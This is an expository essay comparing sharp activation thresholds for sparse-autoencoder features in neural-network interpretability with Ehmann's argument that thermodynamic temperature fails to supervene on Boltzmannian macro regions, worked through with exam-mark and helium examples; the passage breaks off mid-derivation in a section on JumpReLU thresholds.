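# Sharp feature thresholds, supervenience on weights and the comparison with Boltzmannian macro regions

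## What are features, macro regions and supervenience?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look at the numbers a network produces between input and output and try to work out what those numbers stand for. Much of their work concerns features, which are properties of the input that a network seems to represent, such as a text being about tennis. A feature comes in degrees, because its value varies from input to input, but researchers often call it "on" when its value exceeds a threshold and "off" otherwise.

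Physicists similarly draw sharp boundaries in the approach to statistical mechanics that goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann's work of 1877. They divide the continuous space of states open to a gas into regions and treat all the states in one region as alike at the large scale. Alexander Ehmann argued in 2022 that, because of these boundaries, the large-scale values in Boltzmann's framework do not determine thermodynamic values such as temperature.

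If sharp boundaries cause problems for gases, they might also cause problems for neural networks. The question is what determines a researcher's verdict that a feature is on, and what that verdict leaves open. This is hard to state properly without supervenience, the philosophical notion Ehmann used in his argument.

### Supervenience

A set of facts A supervenes on a set of facts B, called the supervenience base, when nothing can differ in A without differing in B, so that B fixes A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy has a different painter and a lower price than the original, so neither of these supervenes on a canvas's microphysical make-up. The arrangement of colours does supervene on it, so the copy must have the same colours in the same places as the original.

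Suppose an exam has a maximum mark of 100 and a pass mark of 50. Two students with the same mark cannot differ in whether they pass, so whether a student passes supervenes on the mark. The mark does not supervene on whether the student passes, since two students can both pass with different marks, such as 62 and 91.

The relation is easy to write as a function. A supervenes on B exactly when A = f(B) for some function f, which in the exam is

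$$f(m) = \begin{cases}\text{pass} & \text{if } m \ge 50\\ \text{fail} & \text{if } m < 50\end{cases}$$

The two formulations are equivalent. If nothing can differ in A without differing in B, then each possible value of B goes with exactly one value of A, and f is the rule that pairs them. Conversely, given such a rule, two things with the same B must have the same A. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011) uses the first formulation: objects with the same bottom-level properties also have the same top-level ones. *What is Stochastic Supervenience?* (2025) uses the function and treats it as the limiting case of a looser relation, in which the bottom-level properties fix only the probabilities of the top-level ones.

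Supervenience is a weak relation, and people often read too much into it. If A supervenes on B, that is no evidence that B supervenes on A, though occasionally both are true, as with the volume and surface area of a perfect sphere. The function from B to A may also be many-to-one. With whole-number marks, for example, 51 different marks all map to a pass.

The function f also doesn't have to be continuous. If examiners award fractions of a mark, a script at 49.9 fails and a script at 50 passes, but the verdict still supervenes on the mark because every mark has exactly one verdict. Supervenience doesn't depend on how close two values of B are, so a jump alone doesn't refute a claim of supervenience.

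The word "cannot" in the definition also matters, because supervenience concerns all possible cases. In a class of two students, one who failed with 40 and one who passed with 70, knowing whether a student passed is enough to work out their mark. But a third student could have passed with 71, so marks do not supervene on whether students pass.

Two sets of facts can also supervene on the same base without either supervening on the other. For example, whether a mark is a pass and whether it is even both supervene on the mark, but neither determines the other. 62 and 63 are both passes, but only 62 is even, and 40 and 62 are both even, but only 62 is a pass. So when one high-level description doesn't determine another, both may still supervene on the same underlying facts.

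In the exam example, the mark determines the verdict only if the pass mark stays the same. If one school passes students at 50 and another at 40, a student with 45 fails at the first school and another student with 45 passes at the second. Across both schools, the supervenience base therefore has to include the pass mark as well as the student's mark.

Supervenience is a weak relation, but it matters in arguments about whether one theory reduces to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone agrees that reduction requires supervenience, though whether supervenience is enough for reduction depends on how one defines reduction. A failure of supervenience would therefore be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reduce thermodynamics to mechanics.

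### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a long calculation that contains a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training fixes them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Let w stand for all the weights together and x for an input. For a language model, x is a stretch of text together with the position in it at which the researcher is looking. (Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

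The basic unit is the neuron. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero, a step known as ReLU. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and receives the numbers 3 and 1, the total is 5 and so is the output. If it receives 1 and 3, the total is −1 and the output is 0. This output is the neuron's activation on that input, written a(x; w). It varies with the input x, and it would also vary with the weights w if somebody changed them.

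In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe networks as deterministic functions whose weights researchers know exactly, and they suggest that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts about it. An activation supervenes on w and x together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are puzzled that such complete knowledge of the low-level facts brings so little understanding of the network at higher levels.

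Most of the neurons that researchers have examined respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things, which makes them "polysemantic". This makes it hard to identify features by finding out what each neuron stands for, which would be the obvious method. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an ideal case that few neurons match. The ideal neuron's activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and altering the neuron pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, and point out that neuroscientists have found the same mixed responses in brains.

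Researchers have therefore turned to combinations of neurons. The activations of d neurons in one part of a network are d numbers, which together give a point, h(x; w), in a d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and how far the point lies along the direction measures how strongly the mixture is present. The linear representation hypothesis holds that meaningful properties of the input correspond to such directions. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in the space whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. They regard the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also warn that finding one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests does not show that the model represents refusal by that direction alone.

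Treating features as directions could explain why single neurons are so hard to read. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network could fit in three features by placing them 120 degrees apart. If the first feature lies along the first neuron's axis, the other two each lower that neuron's number by half their strength, so the number reflects all three. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions that are almost perpendicular and so interfere with each other much less. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use this room to represent more features than they have dimensions. It remains unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons to give each feature its own.

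To find the directions, researchers often train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature i:

$$a_i(x; w) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot h(x; w) + b_i\big)$$

Here e_i is a list of d numbers that says how much each neuron counts towards the feature, and b_i is a constant that shifts the total up or down. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original point from the features:

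$$\hat{h}(x; w) = c + \sum_i a_i(x; w)\, d_i$$

Each d_i is the direction that belongs to feature i, scaled to length one, and c is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts e, b, c and d to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises any activation, which drives most features to exactly zero on any given input. The researchers choose the number λ, which sets how heavily the second term counts relative to the first. The full set of resulting features is the SAE's dictionary.

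In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature in the largest SAE responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Because the features miss up to 35% of the variance, a description in terms of them is approximate even before we reduce each feature to on or off.

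The words "Golden Gate Bridge" are the feature's explanation. Researchers usually arrive at an explanation by reading the inputs on which a feature is most active and looking for what they have in common. The label is a separate thing. It is the yes-or-no verdict that the feature is on for a given input, and it follows a rule much like the examiners':

$$\text{feature } i \text{ is on for } x \text{ when } a_i(x; w) > t$$

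The activation corresponds to the mark, and the threshold t to the pass mark. Researchers set t by various rules, the simplest being to set it to zero. The formula for a_i also contains e_i and b_i, which are not among the weights w of the model under study. They come from a second round of training, on data that someone chose.

### Phase space and macro regions

Statistical mechanics starts from a much larger list of numbers. Frigg and Werndl (2023), in *Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, take the example of a gas in a box. Each molecule needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so the micro state of a gas of n molecules consists of 6n numbers. Phase space is the space of all possible micro states, and the gas traces a line through it as the molecules move. The gas also has a macro state, which consists of human-scale properties such as its volume and local pressure.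 The core assumption of the Boltzmannian approach is that macro states supervene on micro states, meaning that two gases with exactly the same positions and momenta cannot be in different macro states. The map from micro states to macro states is many-to-one, because swapping two molecules changes the micro state but not the macro state. The micro states with the same macro state form its macro region. Since every micro state has exactly one macro state, the macro regions partition phase space, which means they cover it without overlapping.

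This construction works for any system that has a space of states. List and Pivato (2015), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*, build higher-level descriptions by partitioning the lower-level states, as when many different trajectories of a tossed coin all count as "heads". The supervenience relation is then the function that maps each lower-level state to its cell in the partition. Any partition, even an arbitrary one, therefore gives a higher level that supervenes on the lower one. Other properties, such as determinism, may not carry over to the higher level. A system can be deterministic in its exact states but indeterministic in its cells, because two states in the same cell may later move to different cells.

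A threshold partitions the space of activations in this way. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's activation region as the set of points where its activation is above zero. In an SAE of the kind above, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The region and its complement divide the space in two, and a complete list of which features are on picks out one cell of a much finer partition. In a common variant, the Top-K SAE, only the k highest-scoring features stay active on each input. Whether a feature is on then also depends on the other features' scores, and its region can break into several pieces.

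It is clear what the micro state of a gas is, but a network has two candidates: the point h(x; w), which changes with each input, and the weights w, which do not.

### One input and the whole network

"This feature is on here" describes what happens on one input, while "This network has a feature for tennis" describes the network. People confuse the two claims, but they have different logical forms. The first means that a_i(x; w) > t for one particular input x. The second means that some feature i has high activation across inputs about tennis and low activation across the rest, and, on the definition that Barez and colleagues give, that changing this activation changes what the network does with tennis. A network can have the tennis feature even when that feature is off, as it presumably is when the input is a soup recipe.

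Interpretability research has pursued both kinds of description. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a line of work that grew out of asking why a model made a particular decision from one that grew out of asking how it solves a general class of problems. Researchers in the second line began by looking for "global" explanations, which hold across many decisions. Research on circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that work together to produce some behaviour, is split in the same way. Some researchers look for the circuit behind the answer to a single query, and others for the circuit behind a whole capability, which in practice means one that reproduces the model's performance on a chosen set of queries.

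Claims about a whole network rest on a sample of inputs, because nobody can check every possible input. Templeton and colleagues called a feature "dead" if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens, and by that test about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead. Some of those features might have been active on a different sample, so "dead" here means inactive on those tokens, not permanently inactive.

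The difference matters most when the feature is alarming. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to lying and deception. They cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A model needs some representation of deception to follow the plot of *Othello*. Whether that representation is active while the model answers a user's question depends on the value of a_i(x; w) for that input, which can't be determined from a list of the model's features.

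## Why do thermodynamic values not supervene on Boltzmannian macro values?

Thermodynamics describes a gas by quantities such as its temperature, pressure and volume, without mentioning molecules. Statistical mechanics explains these quantities by the way the molecules move, and many philosophers of physics hope to reduce thermodynamics to it. Ehmann (2022), in *Reducing Thermodynamics to Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, argues that the Boltzmannian approach does not yet allow this reduction. He accepts that the micro state of a gas fixes both its thermodynamic temperature and the temperature a Boltzmannian would assign to it, but he denies that the Boltzmannian temperature fixes the thermodynamic one.

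Frigg and Werndl point out that statistical mechanics has no generally accepted framework, so an argument against one formulation may not apply to others. Ehmann argues against what he calls the usual framework, which he takes mainly from their papers. He allows that other ways of dividing phase space might avoid the problem.

### Sharp regions and a limited list of values

In the framework that Werndl and Frigg set out in *Rethinking Boltzmannian Equilibrium* (2015), macro regions partition the states available to the gas. Ehmann splits this requirement into two conditions. "No-overlap" means that no micro state lies in two macro regions, and "exhaustive-cover" means that every micro state lies in at least one:

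$$\Gamma_i \cap \Gamma_j = \emptyset \;\text{ for } i \neq j, \qquad \bigcup_i \Gamma_i = \Gamma$$

Here Γ is the available phase space and the Γ_i are the macro regions. Together the conditions make the boundaries sharp, because every micro state, however close to a boundary, lies in exactly one region.

Ehmann keeps the conditions that the regions leave no gaps and don't overlap because of what could happen without them. If there were gaps, a gas could pass through one and have no temperature or volume for a while, even though its molecules would still have positions and speeds. If the regions overlapped, a gas in the overlap could be both squeezed into a corner of the room and spread evenly through it.

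The regions also need a size, because Boltzmann's entropy depends on it. The entropy of a macro state M is

$$S(M) = k \log \mu(\Gamma_M)$$

where μ(Γ_M) is the volume of its region in phase space and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Physicists use this quantity to pick out equilibrium, the condition in which a gas has settled down, as the macro state with by far the largest region. A region of zero volume would have no entropy, since zero has no logarithm, so Ehmann requires every region to have a volume above zero.

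The molecules of a gas in a box cannot leave the box, and their limited energy limits their momenta, so the phase space available to them has a finite volume. Ehmann infers that this space has room for only finitely many regions. This follows only if the regions' volumes do not approach zero, as he notes in passing, because infinitely many regions could fit if they took up a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the space.

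The argument works even without a smallest size. In a space of volume 1, at most two regions can have a volume of 1/2 or more, at most three can have a volume of 1/3 or more, and so on, so we can put all the regions in a numbered list. Each region has one temperature, so we can list the Boltzmannian temperatures too. But no numbered list can contain the continuum of thermodynamic temperatures between 300 and 301 kelvin, so some thermodynamic temperatures must share a Boltzmannian value.

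If the temperature of a gas can take only the values on a list, the gas cannot warm up smoothly. Its Boltzmannian temperature stays constant while the micro state moves within one macro region, and jumps when the micro state crosses into a region with a different temperature. In thermodynamics, the temperature of the same gas can rise smoothly. Ehmann calls this mismatch the discontinuity problem. He does not claim that real gases change in jumps, and he objects to a model that jumps only if someone wants to reduce thermodynamics to it.

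His most striking example is a gas that spreads out from the corner of a room, in a model with only two macro regions, "in the corner" and "spread out". At the boundary between these regions, a single molecule moving a few microns further makes the gas's volume in the model jump from the corner's to the whole room's. More regions would make the jumps smaller but never produce a smooth curve.

### A calculation with helium

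To show that supervenience fails, Ehmann uses the kinetic theory of an ideal monatomic gas, in which single atoms move about without exerting forces on each other. Helium comes close to this. In kinetic theory the average kinetic energy of the atoms is proportional to the temperature:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} m \overline{v^2} = \tfrac{3}{2} k T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{m \overline{v^2}}{3k}$$

Here m is the mass of one atom and the bar marks the average of the squared speeds. A helium atom has a mass of about 6.65 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms. At 300.2 K the square root of the mean squared speed is about 1,367.8 metres per second, and at 300.7 K it is about 1,368.9.

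Suppose one macro region contains all the micro states with temperatures from 300 K up to, but not including, 301 K, and its Boltzmannian temperature is 300.5 K. A gas at 300.2 K and a gas at 300.7 K then both have a Boltzmannian temperature of 300.5 K. They differ in thermodynamic temperature but not in Boltzmannian temperature, which supervenience rules out.

Ehmann's own version changes the speed of a single atom. If one of n atoms speeds up from v to v + Δv in the same direction and nothing else changes, the temperature rises by

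$$\Delta T = \frac{m}{3k} \cdot \frac{2v\,\Delta v + (\Delta v)^2}{n}$$

In a gas of 10²⁰ helium atoms, speeding up one atom from 1,000 to 1,001 metres per second raises the thermodynamic temperature by about 3 × 10⁻²¹ K. The micro state stays in the same macro region and the Boltzmannian temperature does not change, unless the micro state was at the very edge of the region.

The relations between the two temperatures and the micro state are as follows.

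| Claim | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic temperature supervenes on the micro state | Yes | The momenta of the atoms give the mean squared speed |
| Boltzmannian temperature supervenes on the micro state | Yes | Every micro state lies in exactly one region |
| Boltzmannian temperature supervenes on thermodynamic temperature | Yes | Every temperature belongs to exactly one region |
| Thermodynamic temperature supervenes on Boltzmannian temperature | No | 300.2 K and 300.7 K share the value 300.5 K |

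Boltzmannian temperature supervenes on thermodynamic temperature only if each boundary between regions lies at a single temperature, an assumption Ehmann does not spell out. It holds in the helium example. If a boundary ran through several temperatures, two gases at exactly 300.9 K could lie on different sides of it and have different Boltzmannian temperatures. Ehmann's proof doesn't cover this case because it changes the speed of only one atom, which always changes the average. One atom could speed up while another slowed down just enough to keep the average the same.

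Supervenience fails because a macro value stays the same over a range of temperatures, not because it jumps, although Ehmann presents the failure as a consequence of the discontinuity problem. If a faulty thermometer is correct below 300.5 K and reads exactly one kelvin too high from there on, its reading jumps, but no two temperatures produce the same reading, so the temperature supervenes on the reading. If another thermometer sticks at 300 K until the gas reaches 301 K and then climbs smoothly, always one kelvin behind, its reading never jumps, but a gas at any temperature from 300 to 301 K produces the same reading, so supervenience fails. The regions in Ehmann's argument produce both constant stretches and jumps, which makes it easy to attribute the failure to the jumps.

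### Reduction across levels and within a level

Ehmann's conclusion is narrower than his paper's title might suggest. He holds that reduction between levels succeeds, explaining large-scale facts about a gas by small-scale facts about its atoms. The gas is a collection of atoms, and its pressure is the force they exert per unit area of wall. Its temperature is a measure of their average kinetic energy, so it cannot change unless the atoms move differently. Ehmann credits this reduction to kinetic theory, which physicists can use without partitioning phase space.

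In his view, reduction fails within the large-scale level. Thermodynamic temperature and Boltzmannian temperature are both supposed to describe the same property of the same gas. On a standard account of reduction that goes back to Ernest Nagel, deriving one theory from another requires a bridge law, which here would be a function f that turns each Boltzmannian temperature into a thermodynamic one. No such function exists in the helium example, because f(300.5) would have to equal 300.2, 300.7 and every other temperature in the region. It is normal for one large-scale value to correspond to many small-scale states, but unusual for a single value in the explaining theory to correspond to many values in the theory it should explain.

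This matters to Ehmann because Frigg and Werndl, in a 2019 article he quotes, called Boltzmannian statistical mechanics a true, complete and fundamental theory. Yet it has fewer temperatures than thermodynamics, when one would expect the less fundamental theory to simplify the more fundamental one. Ehmann still supports the project of reduction and offers his argument as a contribution to it. He also says practising physicists needn't worry, since they can always choose regions narrow enough for their purposes.

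A reductionist could reply that the Boltzmannian temperature is an unnecessary middle step, because thermodynamic temperature reduces directly to average kinetic energy and the Boltzmannian value is just a coarser description of the same thing. Ehmann grants that the direct route works but objects that it bypasses the partition, which is the distinctive part of the Boltzmannian approach. So the disagreement is over what the partition is for. If it is meant to define entropy and equilibrium, it can do so without supplying exact temperatures.

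Ehmann also assumes that reduction requires supervenience. After a referee questioned this, he conceded that it may not hold for every kind of reduction, but he maintains that it holds for this one. If two variables describe the same property of the same gas, he finds it hard to see how one could change without the other changing.

### Finer regions and moved boundaries

Narrower regions do not solve the problem. If each region is a thousandth of a kelvin wide, 300.2 K and 300.7 K receive different values, but 300.0002 K and 300.0007 K still share one. The same happens at any width above zero, because the speed of an atom can change by any amount, however small. According to Ehmann, the problem would disappear only if every region shrank to a single micro state. That would amount to having no partition and would leave entropy undefined.

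This overstates what supervenience requires. It would be enough for all the micro states in a region to have the same mean squared speed, which infinitely many micro states can do. These states form a surface in phase space that, like the surface of a ball, has an area but no volume. Werndl and Frigg already measure sizes in this way. An isolated gas keeps its energy, so they define macro regions on a surface of constant energy and use a measure that belongs to that surface, scaled so that each whole surface has size 1. With an unscaled version, every exact temperature of an ideal gas could have its own region and its own entropy.

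That would solve the problem for the temperature of the whole gas but not for every other quantity. For example, the share of the energy in the left half of the box varies continuously over the surface. The micro states with a share of exactly 0.48 have zero area on the surface, so the same problem arises.

In Ehmann's other example, the boundary changes but the gas does not. Two gases at 300.999 K and 301.001 K are almost identical, but a boundary at 301 K gives them Boltzmannian temperatures of 300.5 K and 301.5 K. If we move the boundary down to 300.998 K, the cooler gas joins the warmer one in the upper region. Its macro state has changed, although none of its atoms has moved or changed speed. The new boundary is no better than the old one, because it separates the gas at 300.999 K from one at 300.997 K. Ehmann compares such boundaries to the border between Belgium and the Netherlands,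 where things look much the same on both sides.

Ehmann is troubled by his conclusion that the macro state depends on the partition as well as on the micro state. But macro states still supervene on micro states as long as the partition stays the same, just as passing an exam supervenes on the score as long as the pass mark stays the same. Ehmann himself stresses that a partition does not change once it is chosen.

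Dependence on the partition is also a separate problem from the failure of supervenience. Even if each boundary had only one correct place, 300.2 K and 300.7 K could still share a macro value. Conversely, if two physicists used exact temperature scales with different units, their numbers would depend on the choice of units but would still determine the temperature.

### What the argument assumes

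If we equate thermodynamic temperature with the average kinetic energy of the atoms at each instant, the Boltzmannian temperature in the example is a rounded version of it. A number does not supervene on its rounded value, because different numbers can round to the same value. The mathematics of Ehmann's argument is therefore correct, and a critic has to question either that identification or the need for rounding.

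Equating thermodynamic temperature with mean kinetic energy is doubtful for very small differences. Thermodynamic temperature is defined for a gas in equilibrium, and in thermodynamics such a gas does not change. Werndl and Frigg note that real systems fluctuate around equilibrium. Suppose that 10²⁰ helium atoms exchange energy with surroundings at a steady 300 K. By the standard formula, √(2/(3n)) for n atoms, their total kinetic energy fluctuates by about 8 parts in 10¹¹, equivalent to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ K, while the thermodynamic temperature stays at 300 K. If one atom speeds up by a metre per second, the effect is trillions of times smaller than these fluctuations, so it is hard to see as a change in thermodynamic temperature.

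But if a critic gives up the equation and takes the temperature of the gas to be the steady 300 K of its surroundings, the micro state of the gas no longer fixes its temperature, since the same positions and momenta could occur in very slightly warmer surroundings. The critic then loses the supervenience of temperature on the micro state of the gas, which Ehmann and his opponents both accept. Ehmann also has a version of the argument that doesn't mention atoms. If the gas is treated as a continuous substance and a tiny amount of heat flows into it, its thermodynamic temperature rises slightly while its rounded temperature stays the same.

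The heat has to come from outside because an isolated gas keeps its energy. In an ideal gas all of that energy is kinetic, so one atom cannot speed up unless another slows down, and the temperature in Ehmann's equation cannot change while the gas is isolated. Every micro state on a single energy surface therefore has the same temperature, so a partition of that surface alone contains no two states with different temperatures, such as 300.2 K and 300.7 K, to compare.

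Ehmann therefore needs a partition of a larger space that includes gases with different energies. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) describe one in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, where they include energy among the macro variables after rounding it to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. For 10²⁰ helium atoms, a step of about 0.002 joules corresponds to one kelvin. The left half of an isolated gas can also provide examples, since it can warm up while the right half cools down.

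It is less clear whether a Boltzmannian has to round. *When Does a Boltzmannian Equilibrium Exist?* (Werndl and Frigg 2023) defines macro variables as measurable functions of the micro state. "Measurable" means, roughly, that the micro states whose values fall in any given range form a set with a definite size, which may be zero. The exact temperature of an ideal gas meets this condition, so the definition allows a Boltzmannian to use it as a macro variable. The two temperatures would then be equal, and each would supervene on the other.

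Boltzmannians need ranges of values for entropy and equilibrium. On Werndl and Frigg's account, the equilibrium macro state is the one in which a system spends most of its time, for nearly all starting points. A quantity that keeps fluctuating typically spends no measurable share of its time at any exact value, so only a range of values can count as its equilibrium. Ehmann's argument therefore works against Boltzmannians who use the same regions for every purpose, but not against those who use exact values for temperature and ranges of values for entropy and equilibrium.

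### Blurred and overlapping regions

Goldstein and colleagues describe a way of blurring the boundaries, which they regard as "artificial and somewhat arbitrary anyway". They replace each macro region with a function γ_ν(s), which measures how much the micro state s looks like the macro state ν. For every micro state these weights add up to one:

$$\sum_\nu \gamma_\nu(s) = 1$$

A sharp partition is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Suppose instead that macro states are centred on 299.5 K, 300.5 K, 301.5 K and so on, and that each weight falls linearly from 1 at the centre to 0 one kelvin away. A gas at 300.7 K then has a weight of 0.8 for 300.5 K and 0.2 for 301.5 K, and these weights change continuously as the gas warms up.

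In this example the weights also fix the temperature (0.8 × 300.5 + 0.2 × 301.5 = 300.7), but only because they change whenever the temperature does. If the weights instead stayed at 1 and 0 from 300.2 K to 300.8 K and changed gradually only near the boundaries, there would still be no jumps, but 300.3 K and 300.7 K would have the same weights, so supervenience would fail again.

Blurring also has a drawback, since a micro state no longer has a single macro state and so has no obvious entropy. Goldstein and colleagues mention that one could average the entropies of the macro states according to their weights, but do not commit to this. They expect that, with a reasonable choice of macro states, those with substantial weight at the same micro state will nearly always have similar entropies.

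In his paper, Ehmann promises an alternative framework, and his doctoral thesis, *Worlds in a Stochastic Universe* (2020), contains one that allows regions to overlap. He assigns each micro state a "world", which contains all the micro states whose macro values an observer could not tell apart from those of that state. If the observer's thermometer has a resolution of 0.1 °C, a gas at 23.542 °C and a gas at 23.543 °C lie in each other's worlds but still have different macro states.

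Worlds do not form a partition, because indistinguishability is not transitive. With the same thermometer, the observer cannot tell 23.50 °C from 23.58 °C, or 23.58 °C from 23.66 °C, but can tell 23.50 °C from 23.66 °C. A gas can therefore become noticeably warmer through a series of unnoticeable changes.

Overlaps led to contradictions in the usual framework because each region stood for one macro state. In the thesis, each micro state has its own exact macro values, and its entropy is k times the logarithm of the volume of its world. Supervenience holds again because Ehmann no longer rounds the temperature. He considers a simpler option, keeping the old partition and making its jumps too small to notice, but rejects it because it would still allow only finitely many values.

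Ehmann admits that he cannot show that entropy changes continuously in the new framework. In the simple case of an ideal gas in a fixed box, described by its temperature alone, it does. The volume of phase space below a temperature T is proportional to T^(3n/2), so the volume of a world that extends 0.1 K either side of T is proportional to

$$(T + 0.1)^{3n/2} - (T - 0.1)^{3n/2}$$

which changes smoothly as T rises. This does not settle the matter for gases whose atoms interact or for worlds that depend on several macro variables.

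### What justifies a partition?

Some defenders of the Boltzmannian approach accept sharp regions and argue that the exact position of the boundaries matters little. Goldstein and colleagues remark that the choice of boundaries becomes less important as the number of particles grows. They give the example of a dilute gas, whose entropy for large numbers of particles is close to the value given by a formula of Boltzmann's that does not involve boundaries.

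In the helium example, with 10²⁰ atoms, the phase space below 300 K is only about one part in 10 to the power of 2 × 10¹⁷ of the phase space below 301 K. Extending the 300–301 K region down to 299 K therefore makes practically no difference to its volume or entropy. Raising its upper boundary to 302 K adds about 0.005k per atom to the entropy, which is small compared with helium's total of about 15k per atom at room temperature and atmospheric pressure. Large numbers of atoms thus make entropy much less sensitive to the boundaries, but they don't restore supervenience, because a gas of 10²⁰ atoms in the 300–301 K region can still be at either 300.2 K or 300.7 K.

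Another defence appeals to the laws that a partition reveals. Ehmann cites the philosopher Katie Robertson, who argues that grouping micro states gives a more abstract description with its own explanatory regularities, and that physicists don't group them merely because they cannot observe the details. David Wallace suspects that Boltzmannians would similarly defend their partitions by pointing to the robust large-scale laws they can state in terms of macro states. He raises this in defence of the rival Gibbsian approach, which uses probability distributions over micro states. Boltzmannians criticise Gibbsians for blurring the details, and Wallace replies that Boltzmannian partitions are open to the same criticism.

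Ehmann agrees with Robertson but says his result holds however one justifies the partition. He is right about supervenience, since even a well-chosen region can contain more than one temperature. But the justification affects how much the failure of supervenience matters. The pressure of an ideal gas in a fixed box is proportional to its temperature, so using 300.5 K for every gas between 300 and 301 K gives a pressure that is wrong by at most 0.17%. Someone who needs the pressure to within 1% can therefore ignore the difference between 300.2 K and 300.7 K.

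Wallace also objects that this kind of choice makes Boltzmann's entropy subjective. Goldstein and colleagues admit that different physicists may choose different macro variables and round them differently. They reply that the entropy is still an objective answer to a question, even if people ask that question because of human interests.

Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, in a 2012 book, go further and argue that macro states are both relative to an observer and objective. Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó formalize this idea in *How macrostates come about?*. The observer can be an instrument such as a thermometer. When the thermometer interacts with a gas, only certain combinations of their micro states are possible, so each level of the mercury corresponds to a particular set of micro states of the gas. Those sets are the macro states of the gas relative to the thermometer. A pressure gauge would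 divide the same phase space differently, but physics determines how each instrument divides it.

If Hemmo and Shenker are right, moving a boundary from 301 K to 300.998 K amounts to using a different thermometer, and it is no surprise that two thermometers can give slightly different readings for the same gas. They think the sets of micro states we can tell apart largely match the sets that obey thermodynamic laws, and that this match is a contingent fact about human beings. Gömöri and colleagues add weaker definitions of a macro state, some of which do not require a partition, and suggest that the weakest may suit noisy, error-prone measurements.

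The choice of macro variables can still have large effects. Werndl and Frigg give the example of a pendulum with a lamp that shines red when the pendulum is on the right and swinging back towards the middle, and white the rest of the time. The lamp is white for three quarters of the time, so white is the equilibrium macro state. If the lamp instead shines red whenever the pendulum is on the right, each colour is on half the time and there is no equilibrium, although the pendulum swings as before.

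## Where does interpretability use thresholds?

Interpretability researchers draw sharp boundaries when they decide whether a feature is on for a given input and when they decide whether a feature stands for a given concept. In both cases they turn a continuous value into a yes or no.

### Thresholds inside the autoencoder

An SAE computes a score for each feature, z_i = e_i · h + b_i, before it applies any cut-off. In the ReLU autoencoders described earlier, the feature is on when this score is above zero. Zero looks like a neutral place for a boundary, but training has in effect chosen where it lies. If we write e_i as a length m times a direction v of length one, the activation becomes

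$$a_i = \begin{cases} m\,(v \cdot h - t) & \text{if } v \cdot h > t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{with } t = -\frac{b_i}{m}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses this form to show that t determines both whether the feature is on and the point from which its activation is measured. Suppose that m is 1 and that v · h is about 4 for texts about tennis and at most 1 for other texts. With t = 0, tennis texts get the right activation, 4, but many other texts also turn the feature on. With t = 1, the other texts no longer turn it on, but the activation for tennis texts falls to 3, so the reconstruction contains too little of the feature. Multiplying by 4/3 would restore the 4, but a text with v · h = 2 would then get 1.33 instead of 2.

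Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, separated the two jobs by giving each feature its own threshold θ_i, which is above zero. Their function, JumpReLU, leaves scores above the threshold unchanged:

$$a_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{if } z_i \le \theta_i\end{cases}$$

If θ_i is 1, a score of 0.99 gives an activation of 0 and a score of 1.01 gives 1.01, so the activation jumps at the threshold. In a ReLU autoencoder, the activation rises continuously from zero, and only the on-or-off classification jumps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat the classification of a score of exactly θ_i as a matter of convention. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses JumpReLU, counts such a score as off.

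Training sets θ_i along with the rest of the autoencoder, but this takes a trick. On any one batch of data, a tiny change in the threshold usually changes nothing, because no score lies close enough to cross it, so the usual method of following the slope of the loss gets no signal. The average loss over all possible data does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out its slope:

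$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

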